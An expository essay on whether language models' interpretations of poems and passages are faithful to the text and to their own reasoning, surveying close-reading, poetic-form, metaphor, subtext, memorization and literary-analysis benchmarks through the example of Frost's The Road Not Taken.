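# Faithfulness of Language Models' Interpretations of Songs, Poems and Passages

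## Two ways an interpretation can be faithful

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, will interpret a song, poem or prose passage when asked. An interpretation is a statement of what the text means, with or without reasons. Models usually give reasons, such as a line they quote or an image or change of tone they point out.

A model's interpretation can be faithful in two senses. It is faithful to the text when every quotation in it is real and the text supports, or at least permits, every claim. It is faithful to the reasoning when the reasons the model states are the ones that led it to the interpretation. A reader can check the quotations against the text and argue about the claims, but cannot see the computation that produced the interpretation.

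### A poem and its popular reading

Robert Frost's *The Road Not Taken* (1915) is a convenient example because it is short, famous and widely misread. Its twenty lines describe a walker who comes to a fork in an autumn wood, looks down one road, takes the other, and imagines telling the story far in the future. Most people read it as praise for someone who takes the less used road and is better off for it. In the film *Dead Poets Society*, a teacher recites the closing lines to his pupils as a lesson in nonconformity.

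The poem contains evidence for the popular reading. The speaker finds the second road "grassy" and gives it "perhaps the better claim". In the last stanza he takes the road "less traveled by", and that makes "all the difference". The final three lines, read alone, contain little that contradicts the popular reading.

The trouble is in the middle of the poem, where the speaker calls the second road grassy and then immediately takes it back, saying that people passing had worn the two "really about the same". In the next stanza both roads "equally lay" under leaves that nobody had stepped on. The words "about" and "perhaps" leave room for a slight difference between the roads, but not enough to make this a bold choice of the lonely path. The critic David Orr, in *The Most Misread Poem in America* (2015), concludes that the road the speaker will later call less traveled was traveled as much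 as the other.

This changes the last stanza, which opens "I shall be telling this". There the speaker expects to say one day that he took the less traveled road, which conflicts with what he has just reported about the morning. In one reading Orr sets out, the poem is about self-deception, the habit of crediting our own choices for where we end up. Katherine Robinson (2016), in *Robert Frost*, a guide to the poem for the Poetry Foundation, adds that the speaker's "sigh" could be contented or regretful, and that "difference" doesn't indicate whether his life went better or worse. The popular reading is right only if the difference was a good one.

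### Which readings a text permits

Contrasting "less traveled by" with "really about the same" is a simple example of close reading, which means arguing for an interpretation from the wording, form and style of a short text. *KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests language models on close reading, uses a definition from the critic M. H. Abrams, who stresses how a work's words and figures of speech relate to each other and where they are ambiguous. Robinson draws evidence from the form of Frost's poem, observing that its first twelve lines are one long sentence, which wanders and doubles back while the speaker hesitates. The next sentence, after he has chosen, fills exactly one line.

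Close readers do not expect to converge on one answer. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (Zhi, Long and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on how lay readers interpret poems with AI help, distinguishes close reading from ordinary problem solving by this openness. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) gives an example from Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore", in which the narrator compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the new Jerusalem. The comparison may point to her approaching death. It may also be gentle comedy, with the old woman inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects the city. Both readings can be true. Two scholars might prefer different readings and still agree that a third does not fit the text.

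The philosopher Alan Goldman gives a reason to rule out the third one in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artistic interpretation* (1998). He argues that every work contains elements that competent readers can describe without interpreting. In literature these are words and sentences with their standard meanings. An interpretation is an inference that explains why those elements are there, so it cannot contradict them. Readings of William Blake's "The Tyger" differ wildly, but each has to explain why Blake used a word that ordinarily refers to tigers. Some literary theorists disagree, holding that readers help to produce the text and that communities of critics, rather than the words, decide which interpretations are acceptable. Goldman thinks they exaggerate, and the Frost poem supports him. A reader can take its last stanza as rueful, smug or comic, but any of these readings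 must account for "really about the same", a phrase that the popular reading, in its usual form, ignores.

A better version of the popular reading may be defensible. Robinson finds in the poem a power to shape the past into a story, which keeps some of the emphasis on the self and drops the false claim about the roads. Orr also does not call the poem merely a joke on its admirers, and concludes that it both is and isn't about individualism. Good answers would therefore lose marks under an answer key that accepted only "self-deception". It is fairer to test whether the text permits the reading, and *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, found signs that current models have difficulty with this.

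Frost wrote the poem as a joke for his friend Edward Thomas, who tended to regret whichever path the two of them took on their walks, and he later told Thomas in a letter that the sigh was "a mock sigh". *The Intentional Fallacy* (Wimsatt and Beardsley, 1954; first published in 1946) argued against using a poet's intention to settle what a poem means. Readers don't need the letter if the poet carried out the intention, because the poem shows it, and otherwise the letter describes something that is not in the poem.

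Wimsatt and Beardsley's best example is a stanza by John Donne about the harm and fear that "moving of th'earth" brings. A critic who knew of Donne's interest in the new astronomy took this to be the earth's motion around the sun. They replied that such motion is smooth and never stops, whereas people in the stanza ask what a past event "did and meant", which sounds like an earthquake. The critic's facts about Donne were sound, but the reading went against the words. A language model, which has learned a great deal about authors' lives, could easily make the same mistake.

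Irony is a weak point in the case against intention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* gives the example of Daniel Defoe's pamphlet *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, which many of its first readers took for a sincere attack on religious dissenters. On this objection, only Defoe's intention makes it ironic. Beardsley replied that irony must at least be possible for readers to catch. The irony in Frost's poem is, because the poem describes the roads as equally worn. Readers can see that without knowing what Frost wrote to Thomas, who missed the joke. Many defenders of intention also think it can only determine which of the meanings permitted by the words is the right one. Only the absolute version of their view, on which a work means whatever its author wants it to mean, removes that limit. So asking what the text permits does not require taking a side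 in most of this dispute.

### How a language model produces an interpretation

The model receives the poem and the question as one text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process produces the whole answer, including the quotations and any reasons given for the interpretation.

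This procedure has no separate step in which the model looks up a record of how it reached its conclusion. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that when a user asks a model to explain an earlier output, the explanation is one more run of next-word prediction, which produces text in the form of a justification. Asking for the answer and the explanation in the same prompt changes the wording of both, perhaps for the better, but does not base the explanation on the process that produced the answer.

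Sarkar's title is stronger than the argument supports. The argument is that an explanation cannot reflect facts about the model's own computation if the model has no access to them while writing it. Whether the model has such access is an empirical question. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes the more careful claim that the information that explains an answer may well exist somewhere in the model, but the computation that produces the explanation is not guaranteed to access it. The model could instead infer a plausible explanation from the answer alone. A feature's absence from the explanation also does not prove much, since the model may use a feature of the text in its explanation without naming it.

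The evidence on whether models can access their own processing comes from tasks other than interpreting literature, and it is mixed. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe several facts about their own processing, including how much particular input words influenced the output. A model trained to explain its own computations generally did better than a different model trained to explain them, even a more capable one. That is encouraging, since we would want to know which words influenced a model's reading of Frost. But these models learned from tens of thousands of example explanations, and an ordinary chatbot asked about a poem may have had no such training.

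Two recent surveys reach similar conclusions about models' access to their own inner states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) judges the results to be mixed overall. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that such access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. One of the negative results it reports is from Song and colleagues, who found that models predict their own sampling temperature (how random their choice of words is set to be) no better than that of other models.

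Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps a little, because the reasoning becomes part of the input for the interpretation and can influence it, though it doesn't have to. The title and first line of a famous poem may already have made one reading overwhelmingly likely, whatever reasoning the model writes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) also point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that asking a model for its reasons may itself change the decision. A model asked to explain its reading may therefore give a different reading than it would have given otherwise.

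People do this too. In experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. A student may well take a reading of a Frost poem from a teacher, find the supporting lines afterwards, and sincerely remember getting the reading from those lines.

### Each without the other

Suppose a model says that *The Road Not Taken* is about self-deception because the speaker describes the two roads as equally worn. The line is in the poem and supports the reading, so the interpretation is faithful to the text. But suppose also that the model was reproducing the large body of commentary in its training data that makes this point, and that the title alone was enough to trigger it. Hershcovich and colleagues warn that familiar canonical works make this kind of reproduction more likely. The stated reason would then be a false account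 of how the model reached the reading, even though it supports it. One sign of this would be the model giving the same answer after someone rewrites the poem so that one road really is less worn. Researchers use edits of this sort to test stated reasons.

Conversely, a model can accurately explain how it reached a poor interpretation. Suppose it answers that the poem praises independence of mind, and says it relied on "less traveled by" and "all the difference". If those phrases, and not the rest of the poem, led it to that reading, its explanation is accurate. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the general point that an explanation can faithfully reflect the reasoning behind a wrong answer. In this example, the explanation would be useful to anyone trying to fix the model, because it shows that the middle stanzas had no effect.

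Which kind of faithfulness matters depends on what the answer is for. A student who wants to understand Frost doesn't need to know where a well-supported reading came from. The source does matter to someone who wants to know whether the model can interpret a poem published last week, because there may be no commentary on that poem to repeat.

### Why a convincing answer is not enough

An interpretation is plausible if it convinces a reader, even if it isn't faithful in either sense. Machine learning researchers now use the form of this distinction given by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation of a model's output is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They credit Herman (2017), among others, for these ideas and trace the phrase "faithful interpretability"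 to 1985.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that highlights the words supposedly behind each of its decisions. It highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system do better at their task, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights reveal nothing about how the system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, since people who could already see how the model worked would not need the explanation.

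That warning is about faithfulness to the reasoning. Human judgement is necessary for assessing faithfulness to the text, provided the reader goes back to the lines. Plausibility is not enough here either, since a great many people find the popular reading of Frost plausible even though the poem contradicts it. The judge's knowledge also matters. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a layperson may accept a medical explanation in which a doctor would spot the flaw, and a reader who knows Frost from graduation speeches is in a similar position to the layperson. They also cite studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

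Finally, Jacovi and Goldberg proposed measuring faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and inputs. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find a case where the two differ, and every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. A model might report the basis for its interpretation fairly accurately for an obscure lyric and badly for *The Road Not Taken*, because it can draw on so much commentary about that poem.

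## The steps of close reading and where models fail at them

Pointing out that "less traveled by" conflicts with "really about the same" only begins a close reading of Frost's poem. A reader notices a feature of style, such as the speaker's habit of making a claim and then taking it back, and finds the lines where it occurs. The reader then explains what the feature does, which here is to make the speaker's later story hard to believe. The reader may also connect the feature to something outside the poem, such as Frost's joke about Edward Thomas. A model can go wrong at any of these steps, and an early mistake tends to carry through to the later ones.

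### Close reading as an exam

Sui and colleagues turned these steps into exam questions. Their benchmark, KRISTEVA, follows a six-step method for teaching close reading at the University of Texas at Austin: paraphrase, observe, contextualize, analyze, argue and reflect. The questions cover observing, contextualizing and analyzing.

The researchers made 1,331 multiple-choice questions of 11 types from exam essays in one introductory literature course, taken mostly by first-year students. They started with 49 essays, dropped those graded below 80%, and used GPT-4o to extract the features, contexts and explanations that the remaining students had written about. OpenAI's o1-preview then wrote most of the wrong answers, and the course's instructor checked that every right answer was more reasonable than the alternatives. The right answer to each question is roughly what a good first-year student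 said about the passage.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for random guessing, the best of 19 models and the best of three human evaluators.

| Task | Guessing | Best model | Best evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the feature at a given place | 25.2 | 49.3 | 66.7 |
| Locate a named feature | 24.7 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Describe the feature's elements | 25.6 | 83.3 | 91.7 |
| State the feature's purpose | 22.2 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
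| Choose the most significant feature | 37.7 | 62.3 | 75.0 |
| Explain that feature's significance | 24.1 | 75.6 | 71.4 |
| Choose a relevant context | 25.0 | 67.6 | 75.0 |
| Choose the most significant context | 33.3 | 35.7 | 66.7 |
| Explain that context's significance | 28.2 | 78.9 | 100.0 |
| Match a feature to a context | 24.5 | 47.0 | 71.4 |
| Explain the link between them | 23.1 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

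Models were almost perfect at locating a feature when the question named it, but did far worse when the question gave the location and they had to name the device. Even the best evaluator got a third of the naming questions wrong. Part of the reason may be that naming is a less definite task. Finding an alliteration only requires spotting the repeated sounds, but one phrase can be both a metaphor and an allusion, and the answer key accepts only one label.

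The last two rows differ just as sharply. When a question gave a piece of context and asked which of several features it helps to explain, the best model was right less than half the time. When the question gave both the feature and the context, the best model chose the right explanation of the link 91% of the time. If the same holds when models write freely, they will explain connections well but often choose the wrong ones to explain.

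Some of this gap may come from how the researchers built the questions, though. When the options were explanations of links, o1-preview wrote the wrong ones. In the matching task and the two tasks about what is most significant, the wrong options were other features or contexts from earlier questions. Those three tasks are among the four with the lowest model scores. Language models may find it easier to reject wrong answers that another language model wrote, and Sui and colleagues list this among the benchmark's possible biases.

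### Did people do better?

The three evaluators were doctoral students in the humanities and answered only a sample of the questions. On 10 of the 11 tasks, at least one of them beat every model. But the best model across all tasks, Microsoft's fairly small Phi-4, scored 69.7%, above the evaluators' weighted average of 65.6%.

These results are compatible because the ten-out-of-11 figure uses the score of whichever evaluator did best on each task. With only a handful of questions per task, at least one of the three evaluators will often do well by luck. On choosing the most significant feature, for instance, one evaluator scored 75% and the other two scored zero. The best model is also picked from 19, but luck matters less there because the models answered every question. Compared with the evaluators' average on each task, the best model scores higher on seven tasks, the same on one and lower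 on three: naming a feature, choosing a relevant context and matching features to contexts. It trails by less than eight points on each of those three.

The evidence that trained readers beat these models at the separate steps is weaker than it first appears. It still has some value, because one evaluator reached 74.7% overall and two of the three had trouble getting used to multiple choice, which isn't how people normally read poems. The tasks of choosing the most significant feature or context are best set aside, because the evaluators' average on them was below random guessing. This suggests that the answer key reflects one student's preference more than anything in the passage.

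The models are also old (Phi-4 and o1-preview both date from 2024), and current models may well score higher. The benchmark is now more useful as a guide to which steps to check than as a measure of how good models are.

### Form, metre and rhyme

Poetic form should be one of the easier features to identify, because a reader can count the lines and follow the rhymes. Walsh, Preus and Antoniak (2024), in *Sonnet or Not, Bot?*, tested six models of the time on about 4,100 poems, mostly in English. The models read the text of each poem and chose its form from a list of more than 20. Five of the six had F1 scores above 0.9 on sonnets. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses sonnets or labels other poems as sonnets. GPT-4 also scored 0.87 on sestinas, which repeat the same six end-words in an intricate order. These scores are impressive, given that only 67% of the 15 literary scholars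 in a small companion survey recognized the sonnet they were shown.

People can easily see that a prose poem has no line breaks, or that a concrete poem makes a shape on the page, but models' best average score on such visual forms was 0.64. Walsh and colleagues suspect that models have difficulty with white space. Forms that depend on subject, such as the elegy and the ode, were also hard, with a best average of 0.65.

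A correct label doesn't prove that the model used the poem's form, either. Given only the title and author, all six models scored at least 0.85 on sonnets. This is partly because more than 40% of the sonnets have the word "sonnet" in the title, and memorization may explain more. Given a poem's title, author and first line, GPT-4 could continue 41% of the poems with at least some of the original wording. On blank verse, it scored 0.75 for the poems it had memorized and 0.36 for the rest. On prose poems, it scored slightly lower for the memorized ones, so Walsh and colleagues call the overall effect of memorization inconclusive.

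Sound is a harder problem because text models receive tokens, not syllables. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026), in *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, asked eight models to classify rhymes in Modern Greek poems by where the stress falls and how much of the sound matches. The best result was 53.8%, from Claude 4.5. They point out that the word *parapono* has the syllables pa-ra-po-no, but a model may receive it as par-ap-ono, which hides the part that rhymes. Greek also has several spellings for the same vowel, so two words can rhyme without looking alike. The explanation is sensible, but they didn't test it separately, and their test set had only a few dozen poems.

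Results for metre are similar with newer models. In *Who Can Scan a Verse?*, Calegario and Valença (2026) had 24 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, divide 500 lines of Portuguese verse into metrical syllables and mark the stresses. This is harder than dividing single words, because vowels run together across word boundaries. In "Teus formosos quinze anos", the end of *quinze* merges with the start of *anos*, so eight ordinary syllables become seven. The best model working from instructions alone got 74.1% of syllables right. A version of GPT-4.1-mini trained on 7,040 scanned lines got 93.9%.

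Some of the errors weren't about metre. In a pilot on ten lines, nine models that reason before answering produced no perfect scansions because they reached their output limit, returned nothing or used the wrong symbols. Calegario and Valença found considerably more knowledge of metre when they scored answers without penalizing formatting errors.

Neither the Greek nor the Portuguese study had models write interpretations, so this evidence comes from related tasks. English may be easier for models, which have been trained on far more of it. Still, reading a line aloud is a good way to check a model's claim that the rhythm slows or stumbles to suit the meaning.

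### Six poets grade GPT-4

Models can also avoid errors about form by saying very little. In *Can ChatGPT Really Understand Modern Chinese Poetry?*, Wang, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked six professional poets to each grade interpretations of eight of their own recent poems. The paper is new, but the model tested is an early-2024 version of GPT-4. The model discussed each poem under headings such as content, imagery, rhythm and emotion, and the poet scored most of these from 0 to 100 for how well they matched his or her intentions.

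Wang and colleagues summarize the result as agreement with the poets' intentions in over 73% of cases, but the figure comes from the lowest average score under any of these headings, 73.75 out of 100, and is not a share of poems. Most averages were in the high seventies or low eighties. These scores are hard to judge because each poet marked only GPT-4's readings of his or her own work, and no human critic's readings were marked in the same way.

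The written analysis is more informative than the scores. On rhythm, GPT-4 usually commented on pauses, line breaks and varying sentence length, which are found in almost any free verse. On language, it repeatedly described the poems as succinct and direct. Such remarks are faithful in that nothing in the text contradicts them, but they are hardly close reading, since they would be just as true of many other poems. They still received average scores of 76 for rhythm and 79 for language on the 40 more typical poems.

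GPT-4 reliably found similes that contained a word such as "like" or "as", but was much less reliable when there was no such word. In one poem, a speaker says that when a message arrives on the phone, "I hear your voice". GPT-4 called this personification, although nothing in the line gives human qualities to an object. Errors like this in naming figures of speech were common on KRISTEVA.

GPT-4 also had to pick the most poetic sentence in each of 48 poems. It agreed with the poet on 20, chose another sentence with some poetic quality on 25, and chose one that the poet thought had none on three. Wang and colleagues find this unsatisfactory. That seems harsh, since the poems average more than 15 lines and poets might not agree with each other on the choice. In one error, GPT-4 chose a phrase about grinding an iron rod into a needle and explained it as a metaphor for dedication. That is the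 usual meaning of this old Chinese saying, but the explanation ignored the phrase's role in this poem.

### Metaphor

High scores on metaphor tests require the same caution. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) tested seven models on pairs of sentences from five datasets. The model reads a sentence, usually one with a metaphor in it, and decides whether it entails a second sentence, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. For example, "her mind is a steel trap" entails "she remembers everything". The best model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, averaged 92%.

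The researchers then had another model rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language, and repeated the test. The Qwen model's average fell to 86%, whereas scores should have risen if the metaphors had made the task hard.

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri attribute this to surface features. Many pairs in these datasets come from changing a word or two in an existing sentence. In one pair, spring arrives "with all its blunder" in the first sentence and with all its "splendor" in the second. A model can reject the second sentence by comparing those two words, without working out what "blunder" means when applied to spring. The literal versions are longer and share less wording with their partners, so this shortcut no longer works.

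I expect this is part of the explanation, but the evidence doesn't establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that surface features matter more than understanding.

Some of the paraphrases were faulty. They still contained a metaphor or changed the meaning, as when a fashion house's "muse" became a model who worked there. Shared wording also doesn't explain the differences between datasets. The dataset of naturally written sentences had the least overlap by the researchers' measure, yet the Qwen model scored 90% on it, higher than on two datasets with much more overlap. On Fig-QA, where paired sentences begin alike and end in opposite metaphors, the four smallest models did better with the literal versions, as one would expect if they had trouble with metaphors.

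These tests give the model a paraphrase, often one that shares most of its wording with the original, and have it judge whether the paraphrase fits. With a poem, the model has to produce the paraphrase itself, so its score on these tests is weak evidence about how it will interpret a metaphor in verse.

### Subtext

Subtext, which a story implies without stating, is harder to test because no single phrase contains it. *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested it well by using 25 short stories that nine skilled writers had never put online, so the models could not have seen the stories or any commentary on them. Each writer judged summaries of their own stories. The models were GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, which have long been superseded, so the results are now mainly useful for the kinds of error they show.

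The writers gave full marks for accuracy to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. Llama had to read the longer stories in pieces, which led it to merge some characters and split others. Models that had the whole story still missed things it implied. In one story, a narrator on a mountain summit says "The cold settled into me". The writer meant that the narrator dies there, but the summary had the narrator deciding to stay. In another, the narrator thinks that a man named Arkady "looked nice" and feels warm in the cheeks. Claude missed the attraction and substituted a more conventional one.

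Ten of the stories had unreliable narrators, whose accounts the reader is not meant to trust. All three models scored 0.15 to 0.4 points lower on these, on a four-point scale, though with so few stories the result is only suggestive. In one story, a man who claims to want a small, normal life meets a woman who loves traveling and decides that she is just like him. GPT-4 wrote that the two share a desire for a simple life, repeating the narrator's view as fact. The popular reading of *The Road Not Taken* makes a similar mistake when it accepts the speaker's claim about the road.

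The summaries also contained interpretation, and the writers gave GPT-4 full marks for analysis 56% of the time. One said that a summary "did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done". But when the writers marked individual errors, even the summaries with full marks for analysis had an average of 1.2 unsupported interpretations each.

A drawback of using authors as judges, which also applies to the Chinese poems, is that they may mark down a reading the words permit because it isn't what they meant. Someone who has read only the mountain story might reasonably think that the narrator survives the night. The comment about unintended analysis suggests that at least one writer was open to other readings, but the scores don't distinguish readings that contradict the text from those that depart from the author's intention.

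### What multiple choice leaves out

KRISTEVA's questions give a model information that it would have to work out itself when writing an interpretation. For example, the question about a feature's purpose gives the device's name and location and describes its parts. A model can therefore answer correctly even if, in a free answer, it would have misidentified the device and explained the purpose of something that wasn't there. The benchmark also leaves out the "argue" step, in which a reader combines the observations into a case for one interpretation.

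Multiple-choice questions also give a model no chance to add claims of its own. A free answer may contain a dozen claims and several quotations, and some of these may be wrong even if the central idea is good. A multiple-choice score would not have captured the unsupported interpretations in the highly rated story summaries. A correct choice also doesn't show why the model made it, since the other options may simply have sounded wrong.

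Any fixed answer key gives no credit to a defensible reading that no student happened to write. Hershcovich and colleagues therefore propose setting open-ended assignments, using several human answers as illustrations rather than as a key, and judging any unexpected interpretation against the text. They add that the judge sometimes needs more than the passage, because a later scene may undermine a reading that the passage alone supports.

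Such answers take much longer to grade, and using language models as judges is risky because their scores matched the writers' scores poorly in both the story and the poetry studies. In *The LALA Benchmark*, one of the open-ended tests of newer models, even the strongest models in 2026 still had trouble with literary style and ambiguity.

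## Familiar readings that displace the words on the page

Some of the trouble with style and ambiguity that *The LALA Benchmark* found came from a recurring error, in which a model gave a familiar reading without checking it against the wording in the question. A familiar reading is an interpretation that is common in commentary on a work, or on works of the same type, and that a model can repeat without using the text.

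A model's training data usually include study guides, essays and classroom discussions of a famous poem as well as the poem itself. The model can therefore produce a respectable interpretation from a title alone, such as *The Road Not Taken*.

Relying on a familiar reading instead of the words on the page does little harm to a reader when the commentary is sound and the text is the usual one, but it does more when someone has altered the text or built a mistake into the question, or when a new poem merely resembles many older ones.

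### How much models remember

A model's weights are the numbers that developers adjust in training and that determine its output. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that the weights hold statistical relationships learned from the training data, rather than books stored as files, and that for some works these relationships are strong enough for the model to reproduce the text. Researchers call this memorization. Lemley and Cooper warn against general claims about how much of it there is.

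Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorization for 200 books and 14 models. They took 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. This is the product of the 50 tokens' probabilities, so it is tiny unless each token's probability is very high. At 90% per token, it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. They counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through each book.

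Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, and it could reproduce nearly all of the Harry Potter novel from its first few words. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered 76.8% of the same novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3, although most of its experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

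Models have memorized some famous poems even more thoroughly. In *GhazalBench*, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) gave models Shakespeare's name and one line of a sonnet and asked for the next line. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied it 96.3% of the time, GPT-5.2 92.6%, and Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, 0.6%. In a similar test on two classical Persian poets whom Iranians still quote in conversation, GPT-5.2 completed 44.5% of the couplets by Hafez but only 2.6% of those by Saadi.

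A work's fame helps explain such differences. *OWL* (2025), a study of remembered passages from world literature, found high rates of recall for *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men* and almost none for less prominent books. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) cites D'Souza and Mimno's finding that the best predictor of whether ChatGPT had memorized a poem was its inclusion in a 1983 Norton anthology.

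A model that can't recite a poem may still have learned something about it, so failing to quote a work is poor evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. When Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh gave GPT-5.2 three possible endings for each Saadi couplet, it chose the right one 85.5% of the time. Some of that success may come from judging which line fits best, which a good reader could do without having seen the poem.

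All this is indirect evidence about interpretation, because it concerns remembered wording. A test for exact wording would also miss most remembered commentary, since hundreds of essays can make the same point about Frost in different words. *Speak, Memory* (2023) provides slightly more direct evidence by showing that memorized books can influence answers about other books. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had to fill in a character's name missing from a passage. When they guessed wrong, they were more likely to give a name from a book they had memorized than from one they had not.

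### What LALA measured

LALA, which appeared in October 2026, tests interpretation directly. Seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars wrote its 236 open-ended questions and an ideal answer to each. Many are about grammar, logic or conversation, and some contain traps such as an altered quotation. Six of the contributors graded the answers of 17 models, giving 0 for little or no successful analysis, 1 for a substantial but flawed analysis and 2 for a satisfactory one. The results are given as percentages, so an average grade of 1 becomes 50%.

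Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 72.3%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 64.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.9%. The 17 models averaged 39.7% overall and 35.1% on the 40 literary questions.

That literary mean is a poor guide to how well the best models do, because the 17 include some very small models and two base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training in answering questions. Both base models scored below 3% overall, but they are not the main reason the mean is low. Even if they scored zero on the literary questions, the other 15 models would average only about 40%.

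*The LALA Benchmark* does not break the literary score down by model. Its nearest figures are for a broader group of questions that also covers philology (the study of language in historical texts) and misleading prompts. The researchers counted each skill that an answer to these questions was supposed to show. The three commercial models earned full credit on 52.5% of these skills, compared with 27.4% for the 12 models with public weights and further training.

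Even weak answers usually stayed on topic. GPT-5.6 Sol, an extra grader whose ranking of the models closely matched the human ranking, scored answers to reworded versions of the literary questions at 83.7% for relevance, 36.9% for accuracy and 27.6% for covering the points in the ideal answer. Familiar readings could explain this pattern, since a paragraph about jealousy is relevant to almost any question about *Othello*, but so could a lack of the historical knowledge that some questions require.

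Individual grades are less reliable than the averages. Only one person graded each answer, the graders could see which model had written it, and about 50 of the ideal answers were only examples of a correct response.

### Othello's jealousy and Hamlet the chatbot

One LALA question quotes Othello's speech about his wife, Desdemona, which begins "Excellent wretch! Perdition catch my soul, But I do love thee". He adds that when he stops loving her, "Chaos is come again". The task is to explain how the speech demonstrates his jealous suspicions.

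Othello's speech doesn't demonstrate suspicions. According to the ideal answer, he has none at this point in the play, and the speech expresses complete love. It also cites Samuel Johnson, who explained that "wretch" was then a term of the fondest tenderness. The 17 models earned 10 of the 34 available points (29.4%) on this question, so at least seven of the answers earned nothing.

A familiar reading could easily produce this mistake. *Othello* is famous for its hero's jealousy, and to a modern ear "wretch", "perdition" and "chaos" sound hostile enough to seem like evidence of it. But the question also contains the premise that Othello is jealous, and the models may have accepted it. Asking the same models what the speech shows about Othello's feelings, without mentioning jealousy, would test this. If they answered correctly, the false premise would be the cause.

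A complete answer does need some recall, because the quoted lines don't show where they come in the play or what "wretch" meant around 1600. A model could also reasonably argue that "when I love thee not" prepares the audience for the jealousy to come, as long as it doesn't treat the line as proof that Othello is already jealous.

Another question presents Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style and format of a chatbot's reply. A good answer compares this version with Shakespeare's and explains how the new style changes the meaning and turns the speech into a parody. All 17 answers scored zero. The researchers then reworded the question and collected 170 more answers. GPT-5.6 Sol graded these, giving partial credit to two and no credit to the rest.

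Standard commentary on the soliloquy would earn no credit on this question, because it applies to the original speech and ignores the rewriting. All 17 models scored zero, but the scores alone don't show whether they all recited such commentary. At least one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, instead took the passage as a possible sign that the user was suicidal and offered crisis advice. A single question with a demanding answer key is also too little evidence to conclude that models can't recognize parody in general.

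Models did even worse on a LALA question with no famous source than on the Othello speech. In it, a speaker promises a long backstory and gets the reply "Drop the lore man", which could mean either "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out". DeepSeek R1's answer described the listener as impatient and unwilling to hear it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's described the listener as friendly and eager. The ideal answer gives both meanings, and the 17 models earned only 11.8%. Part of what looks like recall on the literary questions may therefore be a more general tendency to settle on one reading too soon.

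### Five chatbots and one new poem

Chatbots can give familiar readings even of poems that aren't famous. In *Experiment*, the poet X. P. Callahan (2026) tested this with "The History", Callahan's own poem about a patient named Carol, a doctor, and a woman named Donna. The test took place in June 2026, the same month Callahan was publishing the poem, so the chatbots are unlikely to have learned any commentary on it.

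Callahan first wrote down a prediction that the chatbots would say a callous doctor and a cruel health care system had abused a marginalized woman near the end of her life, and that her ally had stood up for her. Callahan then gave an image of the poem to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Grok and Perplexity, asked for comments, and told them to treat the italicized words as speech. All five gave the predicted reading in almost the same words.

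A second prompt asked the chatbots to take a psychological view and consider whether Donna had played a part in Carol's fate. They mostly praised Donna's courage and listed her feelings about the medical establishment. Callahan then gave them a comprehension test with seven questions. They answered five correctly, four of which only required quoting the poem. But they did not use those answers on the final question, and returned to the theme of medical power.

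Callahan believes that a poem can have several valid readings and that the poet's own has no special authority, but objects that the text does not support the model's reading. Callahan attributes that reading to three words that mark a character as poor, unemployed and lesbian, which often appear in stories of oppression and resistance in the training data.

The trial was small. It used one poem, which Callahan picked because it seemed likely to invite this reading, and free versions of the models that may have been weaker than the paid ones. Callahan also judged the interpretations, knowing the real events behind the poem. The trial did not include human readers for comparison, and they might well have given the same political reading.

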